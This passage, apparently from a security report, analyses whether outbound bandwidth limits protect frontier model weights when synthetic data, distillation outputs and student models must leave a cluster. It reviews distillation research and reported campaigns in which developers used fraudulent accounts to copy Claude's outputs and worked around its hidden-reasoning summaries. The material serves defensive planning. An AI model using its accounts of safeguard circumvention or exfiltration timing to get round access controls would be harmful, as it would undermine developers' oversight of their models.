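Synthetic data is an exception to the size premise only if the premise holds for ordinary traffic. In the Redwood Research post that made the original case for upload limits, Greenblatt argues that it roughly does, at least for a developer's best model.

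Greenblatt considered how a developer divides its money between training a model and running it. If a model generated vastly more tokens than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a top model's lifetime use to be at most 10 to 100 times its training tokens, and possibly well below them. He combined this with Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 DeepMind result that a training budget is best spent at about 20 training tokens per parameter, and concluded that the number of generated tokens might be in the same range as the number of parameters.

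The premises allow a much wider range than that. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter generates 20 per parameter if it produces as many tokens as it was trained on, and 2,000 if it produces 100 times as many. It generates one token per parameter only if its lifetime output is a twentieth of its training data. Even then, the text could be four times the size of the weights, because a token of text takes four bytes and a parameter may take one. Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty in his proposal. To bring the volume down, he relied on compression and on the fact that models process far more tokens as input than they generate.

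In his estimate for a future GPT-6, the size of the synthetic data relative to the weights depends heavily on compression. He assumed 100 TB of weights and imagined the model writing a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. As plain text, that is 3,200 TB, 32 times the size of the weights. He hoped to compress the text more than 300-fold, to a tenth of a bit per token. It would then take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

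Greenblatt also warned that the argument doesn't cover weaker models. Developers train these on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, and then use them heavily. Many of the models a developer would choose to generate data in bulk fit this description.

Usage figures for Trinity Large allow a rough check of Greenblatt's guess that the numbers are similar. DatologyAI says the model served 3.37 trillion tokens, or 8.4 per parameter, in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. If we assume a tenth of those tokens were output, the model wrote 0.84 tokens per parameter. That is 1.3 TB of text, against 0.8 TB of weights at two bytes per parameter, so the guess is about right for two months on one service. The total would be several times higher if we counted a longer period and everyone else who runs this open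 model.

### Daily traffic at the largest developers

A lifetime total is of little use for judging a daily limit. The guess that OpenAI's daily text output is about the size of a frontier model's weights puts both at roughly 1 TB. The output figure is based on OpenRouter's traffic of about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. It assumes that half of those tokens were output, at two bytes each, and that OpenAI's volume was four times OpenRouter's. But those inputs give 4 TB, not 1 TB. At four bytes a token, they give 8 TB, or 1.6 TB if only a tenth of the tokens were output.

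Companies' own counts give larger figures. OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models, handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, excluding ChatGPT. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API traffic was nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, in October 2026, up 40% in three months.

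These totals include both users' prompts and the models' answers, but only the answers count towards an outbound limit. If a tenth of the tokens are output, OpenAI's API sent about 3.5 TB of text a day in late 2025 and Google's sends about 18 TB now. If half are output, the figures are 17 TB and 92 TB. Some of the output is reasoning that the companies don't show to users and could keep inside the cluster, which would lower the volume further. The estimates are therefore uncertain by at least a factor of five, and they don't include the chatbots.

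The size of the weights is a little less uncertain. Anthropic describes its own as "multi-terabyte". Elon Musk has put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 at 6 trillion. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, that would be 1.5 to 3 TB for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and 3 to 6 TB for Grok 5. A range of 1 to 10 TB seems reasonable for a frontier model, and the example cluster's 2 TB is towards the lower end.

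A company's total output also has to be divided among its clusters, because each cluster that serves a model holds a full copy of the weights and a thief needs only one copy. If Google's API output of 18 TB a day came equally from ten clusters, each would send 1.8 TB a day, about the size of the weights in the example. Unless the developer compressed the answers first, a limit high enough for that traffic would let a thief take the weights out in roughly a day. For a large public service, uncompressed user traffic alone probably makes the size premise false.

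Synthetic data would add little to the outbound traffic of such a cluster. The cluster already sends 1.8 TB of ordinary answers a day, or a trillion tokens every 2.2 days. Sending a trillion tokens of synthetic data over three months would add about 44 GB a day, or 2.5%.

On a cluster that serves only the developer's own staff, as an isolated research cluster would, the generation run determines how high the limit has to be. In an informal tally from early 2026, about 20 people working on AI safety, who made heavy use of coding agents, received around 5 GB of model output a week between them. At the same rate, a thousand staff would receive about 36 GB a day. That would fit under the example cluster's limit of 50 GB a day, at which stealing the weights would take 40 days. A trillion tokens of pretraining text would equal 111 days of staff traffic.

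## How much of a model's capability its outputs carry

The volume ratio describes how much room a generation run gives someone who wants to steal the weights, but not how much the outputs themselves would be worth to a thief. The asset premise, that the weights are the thing to protect, weakens to the extent that a student model trained on a model's outputs can do what the original does.

Controlled experiments clearly measure how much capability a student model gains from another model's outputs, but mostly for students far below the frontier. The evidence at the frontier includes accusations by US companies and agencies that Chinese developers have collected the outputs of commercial models on a huge scale. Nobody outside the accused companies can see how good their models would have been without any such outputs.

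### What determines how good a student becomes

From their training runs at Apple, Busbridge and colleagues derived a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants the researchers fitted to their results. A larger student or more tokens makes the bracket smaller, which moves the student's loss towards the teacher's, though each doubling of the data helps less than the one before.

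The factor g depends on the teacher's loss, L_T, and on the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. A better teacher lowers L_T, which the student's loss approaches, but raises g because its predictions are harder to imitate. For a weak student, the increase in g eventually outweighs the drop in L_T, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This is known as the capacity gap. In the formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss.

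Busbridge and colleagues also found that a developer who would have to train a teacher just to distil one student would do better to spend the whole compute budget on training the student in the ordinary way. Distillation is more efficient only when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Someone who steals a finished set of teacher outputs benefits most, because the victim has already trained the teacher and run it to produce them.

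The Apple student models learned from the teacher's full probabilities on English web text, so the formula describes general language ability and may not hold for students that learn from written reasoning.

### Reasoning skill fits in a few gigabytes

The best-known example of distilled reasoning comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 training samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems that an earlier version of the model had solved. The samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, or 17 GB of text. The model's weights take 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so the text is about 2.6% of their size. The text would take about eight hours to leave the example cluster.

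DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these included four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DeepSeek reported that the fine-tuned models did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

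The student with 7 billion parameters, about 1% as many as its teacher R1, scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. It scored 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. R1 scored 79.8% and 71.5% on the same tests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the student's size, scored 15.0% and 24.6%. The student therefore closed more than half of the gap between the ordinary model and R1 in mathematics, but less than a fifth of it in science. The student started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two subjects.

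These student scores come from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project to find the best recipe for such data. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, each time changing one step of the recipe, generating 31,600 samples and fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter chat model on them. They then used the best recipe to make 1.2 million samples. Training on these raised the chat model's average score on 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3, compared with 42.9 for R1's student of the same size. If the samples are about 10,000 tokens each, like Olmo 3's, the whole set is 48 GB, just under a day's allowance for the example cluster.

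Two of their findings would help a thief. Removing answers that looked wrong did not improve the student, so stolen samples would need little checking. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, so a set built from relatively few questions can still be valuable.

All these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and most are now easy for frontier models. The experiments show that a small amount of text can transfer skill in competition mathematics and programming to a much weaker model, but not that it could bring that model close to a current frontier model on week-long research or engineering tasks.

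### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

Guha and colleagues expected to use R1 as the teacher because most similar projects did, but they got better results from QwQ-32B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. A student trained on 31,600 mathematics samples from QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 over eight tests, against 41.6 for one trained on samples from R1. Yet R1 is the stronger model on several of those tests, by 23 points on one set of engineering entrance questions.

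In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely. They had 11 teachers each solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students separately on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the generation three times and averaged the results. The table gives some of the scores on four mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen3, 14 billion | Student: Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Student: Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
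|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 72.7 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |

The choice of student matters far more than the choice among good teachers. When trained on R1's solutions, the largest student scored 77.1 and the smallest only 29.6. A 4-billion-parameter teacher did about as well as R1 for the largest student and better for the two smaller ones. Students also did worse with teachers from unfamiliar model families, such as OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, probably because the style of reasoning was too different from their own.

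Yang and colleagues found that a student model learns most from solutions it would have been unlikely to write itself, but whose tokens still rank fairly high among its candidates at each step. They divided the average token rank by the average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave each token). Solutions with a lower ratio tended to produce better students, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Computing the ratio takes one pass through the student model and no training, so a developer could use it to roughly estimate which of several datasets would teach a given open model most.

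These results suggest that a developer deciding whether a dataset may leave the cluster should judge it by what it adds to what a thief could already generate. If an open model with 4 billion parameters writes equally useful solutions to competition problems, a thief gains little by stealing a frontier model's solutions to the same problems. The thief gains more from solutions to problems that no open model can solve, because there is no other source for them. The experiment doesn't cover that case, because every teacher in the table could solve most of the test problems.

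### A partial copy of a dataset is still useful

An outbound limit protects weights partly because a thief needs nearly all of them. Each layer of a model takes the previous layer's output as its input, so someone with only the first half of the layers cannot produce an answer. If defenders interrupt a theft from the example cluster on day 20 of 40, they have probably prevented most of the harm. But a thief could first send a heavily rounded version of every weight, which would still run, though badly, or could try to retrain the missing parts at considerable cost.

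A dataset has no such threshold, because each sample can teach the student something on its own. Guha and colleagues ran experiments that allow a rough estimate of how much a student learns from an early portion. They trained the same starting model on 31,600 samples in a single subject and later on the full set, which has 850,000 mathematics and 250,000 programming samples. The averages below cover three tests in each subject.

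| Subject | Before training | With 31,600 samples | With the full set | Share of the subject's samples | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.3 | 71.6 | 84.2 | 4% | 67% |
| Programming | 17.3 | 29.5 | 42.6 | 13% | 48% |

The shares are approximate because the final model also learned from samples in other subjects, but 4% of the mathematics samples produced two-thirds of the improvement. At 10,000 tokens each, 31,600 samples take up 1.3 GB and could leave the example cluster in under 40 minutes. If defenders took a day to notice and stop a theft, only a fortieth of the weights would have left the cluster, but a dataset of this size would have left long before.

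The curve is less steep in some subjects. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes a chemistry model trained on between 50,000 and 360,000 filtered samples. Its score on chemistry tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5 over that range and had not levelled off, so a thief who took only the first 50,000 samples would have missed that gain. Scores on related tasks hardly changed, and those on unrelated tasks fell slightly.

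A small dataset can also carry almost no capability if the recipe for making it is poor. An early forerunner of the OpenThoughts data had 17,000 samples, and the model trained on it scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than the ordinary chat model's 15.0%. The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of how damaging a leak would be, and a developer that has spent months refining its recipe loses more with each gigabyte leaked.

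### The campaigns against commercial models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) for 3.4 million, and MiniMax for 13 million. The developers mostly sought skill in programming, using software tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

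The counts grew quickly after that. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also gave counts for four other companies, which brought the new total to about 190 million.

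Anthropic reports the number of exchanges but not their length, so converting them to bytes requires a guess. In an Interconnects article, Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 0.6 to 1.6 TB of text, or 30% to 80% of the size of the example cluster's weights.

A much lower figure follows from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The advisory says that six companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Taken literally, that is around 1,000 tokens per exchange, and each billion tokens is only 4 GB. The agencies may not have meant the phrase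 as an estimate, since "billions" could also describe 400 billion tokens. The table below uses 1,000 tokens per exchange as the low figure and 25,000 as the high one.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Text, low | Text, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.6 GB | 15 GB |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 14 GB | 340 GB |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | 13 million | 52 GB | 1.3 TB |
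| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 1.6 GB | 40 GB |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 600 GB | 15 TB |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 92 GB | 2.3 TB |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 14 GB | 340 GB |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 48 GB | 1.2 TB |

The true figures could be near the low end, because one exchange in a long programming session is often a single short step. Not all of the text became training data, either. Anthropic says that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up text Zhipu had already collected. Even so, the low estimate for Alibaba is 35 times the size of the dataset used to train R1's student models.

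An outbound limit would not have stopped the campaigns, because the text left as ordinary answers to accounts that looked like customers. Any limit low enough to restrict the campaigns would also have turned customers away.

Each gigabyte of the copied text also probably carried less of the model's capability than a gigabyte that a developer generates to train its own student models. Claude shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so the companies had to circumvent this restriction to get more. One of them tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and most failed. Others started a new session and had Claude expand the coded reference that stands in for its reasoning. A developer's own generated data contains the full reasoning traces and perhaps also logits, which Lambert notes are not available through the commercial interfaces. A thief who reached that dataset would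 not have to extract the reasoning, which was the hardest part of these campaigns.

### Core of the work, or a head start

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and say that distillation saves the companies time and money. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

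The companies wanted the outputs badly enough to run thousands of false accounts, but that doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from those outputs. The advisory lists a dozen models as distilled by DeepSeek to train R1 and V3, but several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out well after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

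Lambert disagrees with the agencies about the effect of distillation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that teacher outputs are useful mainly at the start of post-training, when a model learns what good reasoning looks like from around a million examples. The developer then goes through a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by a great deal of reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of performance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The exception is a domain new to the student, where a frontier model's answers can be very useful for getting started.

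Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says on his blog that distilled data gives a model an easy start, but that the big improvements come when it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. This practice has to use the student model's own attempts, so another model's outputs can't replace them. A developer without a teacher model could have its own model try each problem many times, then train it on the successful attempts. This wastes some computing power, but he thinks getting started is rarely what holds a developer back. Building varied problems without loopholes that the model could exploit is much harder.

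DeepSeek's results support him, at least for a large model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a sister model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no example solutions. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, almost as much as the finished R1. The examples and later training helped much more with other tasks. R1 had a rating of 2,029 on competitive programming problems, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero, and R1 was far better at following instructions and at ordinary conversation.

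R1-Zero isn't a clean test, however, because its base model may have learned from a stronger model before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says that it pretrained the base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data in the final phase, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero also had 671 billion parameters. For its small models, DeepSeek found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone, so the benefit of distillation probably depends on the size of the student.

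How much capability the outputs carry probably also depends on the task. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and DeepSeek reports that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. The advisory lists creative and professional writing, legal work and coaching, which are tasks of this kind, among what DeepSeek took. A strong model's outputs could matter more for these tasks than Millidge's argument implies.

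The distinction between starting data and reinforcement learning also leaves out some uses of a teacher model. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude help develop its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises), and Zhipu had it write tasks, test solutions and grade other models' outputs. Lambert doubts that using Claude as a grader achieved much, partly because of the cost. But he says that finding good problems, especially ones with a suitable environment, is now often harder than getting the answers. If so, a developer should count a set of tasks with working checks among its most valuable outputs, even if it is much smaller than the set of solutions.

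The two sides directly contradict each other about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also complained of a lack of evidence when US officials first made such claims in July, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to distil Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

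China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't show whether the companies used false accounts.

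A direct test would take one base model and train it twice with the same reinforcement learning, starting once from a frontier model's solutions and once from solutions the base model found itself. If the final scores were close, Lambert and Millidge would be right for that kind of task. The accused companies could run this test, and so could any large developer with its own models. Outsiders could look for weaker evidence:

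- If Anthropic's newer defences cut off most of the supply, models that relied on it should fall further behind. The effect might be slow to appear, because the companies still have the text they collected and can use other teachers.
- Training records would show when each company fixed its data and how much of it came from Claude, which would settle cases such as Kimi K3.
- If distillation does most of the work, the students should be strongest on the tasks the campaigns targeted and weaker on similar tasks they left alone.

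Until someone publishes such evidence, the head-start view seems better supported for large models on tasks with checkable answers, and the question is more open for everything else. A head start is still worth stealing, because it would save time for a rival with good reinforcement learning. A group without it would get a student model roughly like R1's, which learned a great deal from 17 GB of text without any reinforcement learning.

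### What outputs do not carry

Stolen weights have every ability of the original model, and the thief needs only the hardware to run them. To benefit from a stolen dataset, the thief needs a base model, the computing power to train it and the skill to use the data well. Lambert points out that adding a teacher model's outputs to the training data sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

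Factual knowledge seems to transfer less well than methods of reasoning, at least to small student models. The OpenThoughts model's average score more than doubled, but its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. A student can learn to check its work from a few thousand solutions, but the only facts it can learn from them are the ones they mention.

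A student can surpass its teacher, though. Some of the Apple students ended with a lower loss than their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation. A student can combine what it learns from the teacher with other data and further training.

Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or cyber-offence even when the training exchanges contained little about either, because general reasoning carried over. Anthropic gives no scores or dataset sizes, so the strength of the effect is unclear. If the finding holds, a developer can't assume that a large set of mathematics and programming solutions is harmless just because it contains no biology.

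Anthropic's safeguards against misuse do not leave with the outputs. They include monitoring, filters around the model, and the model's trained refusals. No set of outputs contains the monitoring or the filters, and a student model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, which someone collecting useful solutions has little reason to keep. A student distilled from stolen data would be weaker than the teacher, but its owner could use it without anyone else's restrictions, which is what worried Anthropic about stolen weights in 2025.

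## Training the smaller model inside the protected cluster

A developer can keep a dataset from crossing the cluster's boundary by training the student inside the cluster, where the teacher generated the data. With this approach, called co-location, only the finished student has to leave. The two models can run on separate machines, as long as both are inside the same boundary.

### Nested data centres

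Greenblatt sketched a version of co-location in his Redwood Research post. He proposed an intermediate data centre, for approved researchers who use the model heavily, between the inner data centre that holds the weights and the outer one that deals with users. The inner centre would have a limit on what it sends to either of the others, and the intermediate centre would have its own limit on what it sends out. Greenblatt expected that the data for many types of research would never need to leave the local network. He also suggested subsidising other heavy users to work there.

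If the student trains in the intermediate centre, its training data must still cross the inner limit. But the developer can loosen that limit, because stolen weights would also have to cross a second one. Suppose the example cluster becomes the inner centre and may send 570 GB a day to the intermediate one, enough to deliver a trillion tokens of text in a week. The intermediate centre may send out only 50 GB a day. A thief could copy the weights into the intermediate centre in three and a half days, but would need another 40 days to get them out. This arrangement works only if the developer guards the intermediate centre almost as well as the inner one, which is harder because people work in it.

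In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that need high data volumes inside the Weight Enclave, so that their traffic uses none of the boundary's bandwidth. They also want enclaves to contain only necessary software, and a training system adds a lot of it. A developer therefore has to weigh the boundary traffic saved by training inside the enclave against the extra code that an attacker could exploit.

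A training system that rebuilds the teacher's logits from hidden states needs the teacher's output layer, which is part of the protected weights. Under the draft, every system with direct access to those weights stays inside an enclave, so there is less choice about where to run the training system.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

The methods described so far train the student on a finished dataset, which a developer can generate in one place and use in another. In on-policy distillation, the student writes text during training and learns from the teacher's judgement of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having a chess coach grade each of your moves, whereas learning from a fixed dataset is more like watching a grandmaster, who rarely gets into the positions where a beginner needs help.

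One round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a batch of prompts and writes responses. The training system records the probability that the student gave each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the responses. It writes nothing, so a single pass through the text is enough to compute the probability it would have given each of those tokens.
3. The teacher's log-probabilities go back to the training system, which subtracts the student's from them.
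4. The training system adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

In symbols, the score for the token a chosen at position t is

A_t = log p_teacher(a) − log p_student(a).

If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3, and training pushes the student away from that token. If the student gives 30% and the teacher 60%, the score is about +0.7.

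If the student trains outside the cluster, its responses enter the cluster, which doesn't count towards an outbound limit, and the teacher's scores leave it. The amount of outbound data depends on what the teacher returns. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes the version with the least data, in which the teacher returns one log-probability per token. Each batch has 512 responses. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per response, that is 5.1 million tokens per batch. The table shows the outbound data for batches of this size and how long the example cluster would take to send 150 of them, about the number of steps in Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment.

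| What the teacher returns for each token | Bytes per token | Data out per step | Time to send 150 steps at 50 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One log-probability | 4 | 20 MB | 1.5 hours |
| Top 64 logits | 512 | 2.6 GB | 8 days |
| Final hidden state, Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 42 GB | 126 days |
| Full logits, Qwen3-8B | 303,872 | 1.6 TB | 13 years |

One number per token fits within the limit, but developers disagree about whether it is enough. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, training on the chosen token alone gives noisy updates and often becomes unstable, so DeepSeek uses the full set of logits. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Xiaomi and several universities, compared one number per token with the top 64 logits and found that the single number worked slightly better.

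Measurements from real systems show that the richer signals add up quickly. *DisaggKD* (Tu and Dong, 2026) reports training a 9-billion-parameter student on existing text, with its 35-billion-parameter teacher on separate machines in the same cluster. The teacher sent 34.4 GB of hidden states for each step of 4.2 million tokens, and a step took about 74 seconds. The cluster's internal network handled this easily, since each receiving processor's link could carry its share in less than a tenth of a second. Across the example cluster's boundary, the same traffic would use up a day's allowance in under two minutes, or just under four if each state were sent once instead of to two processors.

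Returning a teacher's log-probabilities can be a bottleneck even on ordinary servers. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* when they moved a 235-billion-parameter teacher to an external server at Hugging Face. They made the messages about five times smaller by packing the numbers in binary form.

Data volume is only one reason to train the student in the same cluster as the teacher. Each batch depends on the update before it, so nobody can prepare the scores in advance and approve them as one file. If a reviewer took an hour over each batch, a run of 150 steps would spend 150 hours waiting for review. Training the student outside the cluster also requires a live two-way connection, which rules out a one-way device and lets whoever controls the outside machines query the protected model. Ma and colleagues run each teacher as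 a separate service that scores finished responses while the student is still generating others, which adds almost no time to the run. That design depends on quick replies, which are easy to provide within one cluster.

An offline variant removes the constant exchange. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* examines Lightning OPD, in which the student writes all its responses before this stage of training begins and the teacher scores them once. The developer could send a copy of the student into the cluster and take out a single file of responses and scores. However, the stored responses stay fixed while the student changes during training, so the scores may increasingly apply to text the student would no longer write.

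### What the exchange gains

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which tried both methods on a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

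During 2026 several developers extended on-policy distillation to use many teachers at once. A common problem is that reinforcement learning on one skill can weaken another. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the developer makes several copies of one model, trains each as a specialist, and uses the specialists to teach a fresh copy, sending each prompt to the specialist for that subject. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with this method and used more than ten teachers. Lambert says post-training in general is becoming more dependent on it.

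Ma and colleagues measured the gain on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and three specialists, in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. On their scale, 0 is the starting student and 1 is the level of the separate specialists. On-policy distillation reached 0.937, and the next best method, reinforcement learning on all three subjects together, reached 0.882. They also trained a student on a fixed set of the specialists' responses, as a developer would if it sent the data out, and that student reached 0.824. It matched the specialist at following instructions but made up only 65% of the difference in software engineering, so the performance lost by training elsewhere may depend heavily on the subject.

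The researchers then applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests.

The gains depend on how the training is set up. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model. The plain method recovered only 35.6% of the improvement that separate specialists had achieved, while mixed reinforcement learning recovered 49.3%. One cause was that instruction-following prompts have short answers, so they made up 20.3% of the prompts but supplied only 0.99% of the tokens that the student learned from. After the researchers rebalanced the subjects and corrected out-of-date scores, the method recovered 83.4%. Ma and colleagues average the training signal over the length of each response, which may have partly prevented the imbalance between short and long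 answers.

In both teams' experiments, the student is the same size as its teachers. If the teachers are versions of a protected frontier model, the student is too, and it has to stay in the cluster anyway. A developer can choose where to train the student when it is weaker than its teachers, which *MOPD-Router* (2026) calls strong-to-weak distillation.

The evidence for that case is mixed. Patiño and colleagues used much larger teachers to raise a 4-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2025 by more than 39 points. But when Ma and colleagues replaced their teacher, a mathematics specialist, with a stronger 235-billion-parameter model, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its starting point of 54.5%. When they used the top 64 logits, training collapsed and the student scored 0.4%. At the start of training, the larger teacher's probabilities were about five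 times further from the student's than the specialist's were.

A student's outputs probably need to somewhat resemble its teacher's before the teacher's scores are useful. Thinking Machines Lab first trained its student on 400,000 prompts answered by a model similar to the teacher, and Lightning OPD requires the same teacher for the initial data and the scoring. A developer that wants to distil a protected model on-policy should therefore plan to do both the initial training and the on-policy training inside the cluster.

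### The student as an outbound file

An 8-billion-parameter student at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB. Training it on the trillion-token text dataset outside the cluster would mean moving 4 TB out, 250 times as much data. At 50 GB a day, copying the student out of the example cluster takes about 8 hours, compared with 80 days for the dataset.

The saving applies to the finished weights. To continue training outside, engineers also need the optimiser state, the running record that the training process keeps for each parameter. Tu and Dong count 12 bytes per parameter for this, which increases the file to 112 GB and the export time to more than two days. Exporting every trial version for outside testing would also reduce the saving, since the daily allowance covers only three students of this size.

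Training the student inside the cluster doesn't always reduce the volume of data that leaves. A token of text takes four bytes and a parameter takes two, so the student is smaller than its dataset only if it trained on more than one distinct token for every two parameters. Pretraining easily meets this condition. The example post-training set is only 40 GB, so a student with 8 billion parameters would be smaller, at 16 GB, but one with 70 billion would be larger, at 140 GB. Sending out the text would use less bandwidth than sending out the larger student, though it would also expose the text.

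The outbound file can be smaller still if only an adapter is trained, which is a small set of extra weights that sits on top of an existing model. Nagesh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this at the American company Calix. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* describes how they distilled six telecom specialist models into one student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an adapter. An adapter of that design has about 168 million parameters and takes up 336 MB, which could leave the example cluster in ten minutes. The recipient would also need the underlying Llama model. Training took 2,000 rounds and produced 67.9 GB of hidden states, all of which could stay inside the cluster.

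### Whether the student needs the same protection

A student model is easy to send because it is small, but this also makes it easy to steal. Patiño and colleagues, for example, used distillation to replace a model that needs over 400 GB of memory with one that fits in 8 GB. A thief can also run a stolen student immediately, whereas a stolen dataset must first be used to train a model.

The outbound limit does little to protect the smaller model (the student). Stealing the teacher takes 40 days under the limit. For stealing the student to take as long, the developer would have to cut the limit to 400 MB a day, which is far too little for most clusters to do their work. If the student needs strong protection, the developer has to use other controls, such as restricting who can read the file that holds its weights.

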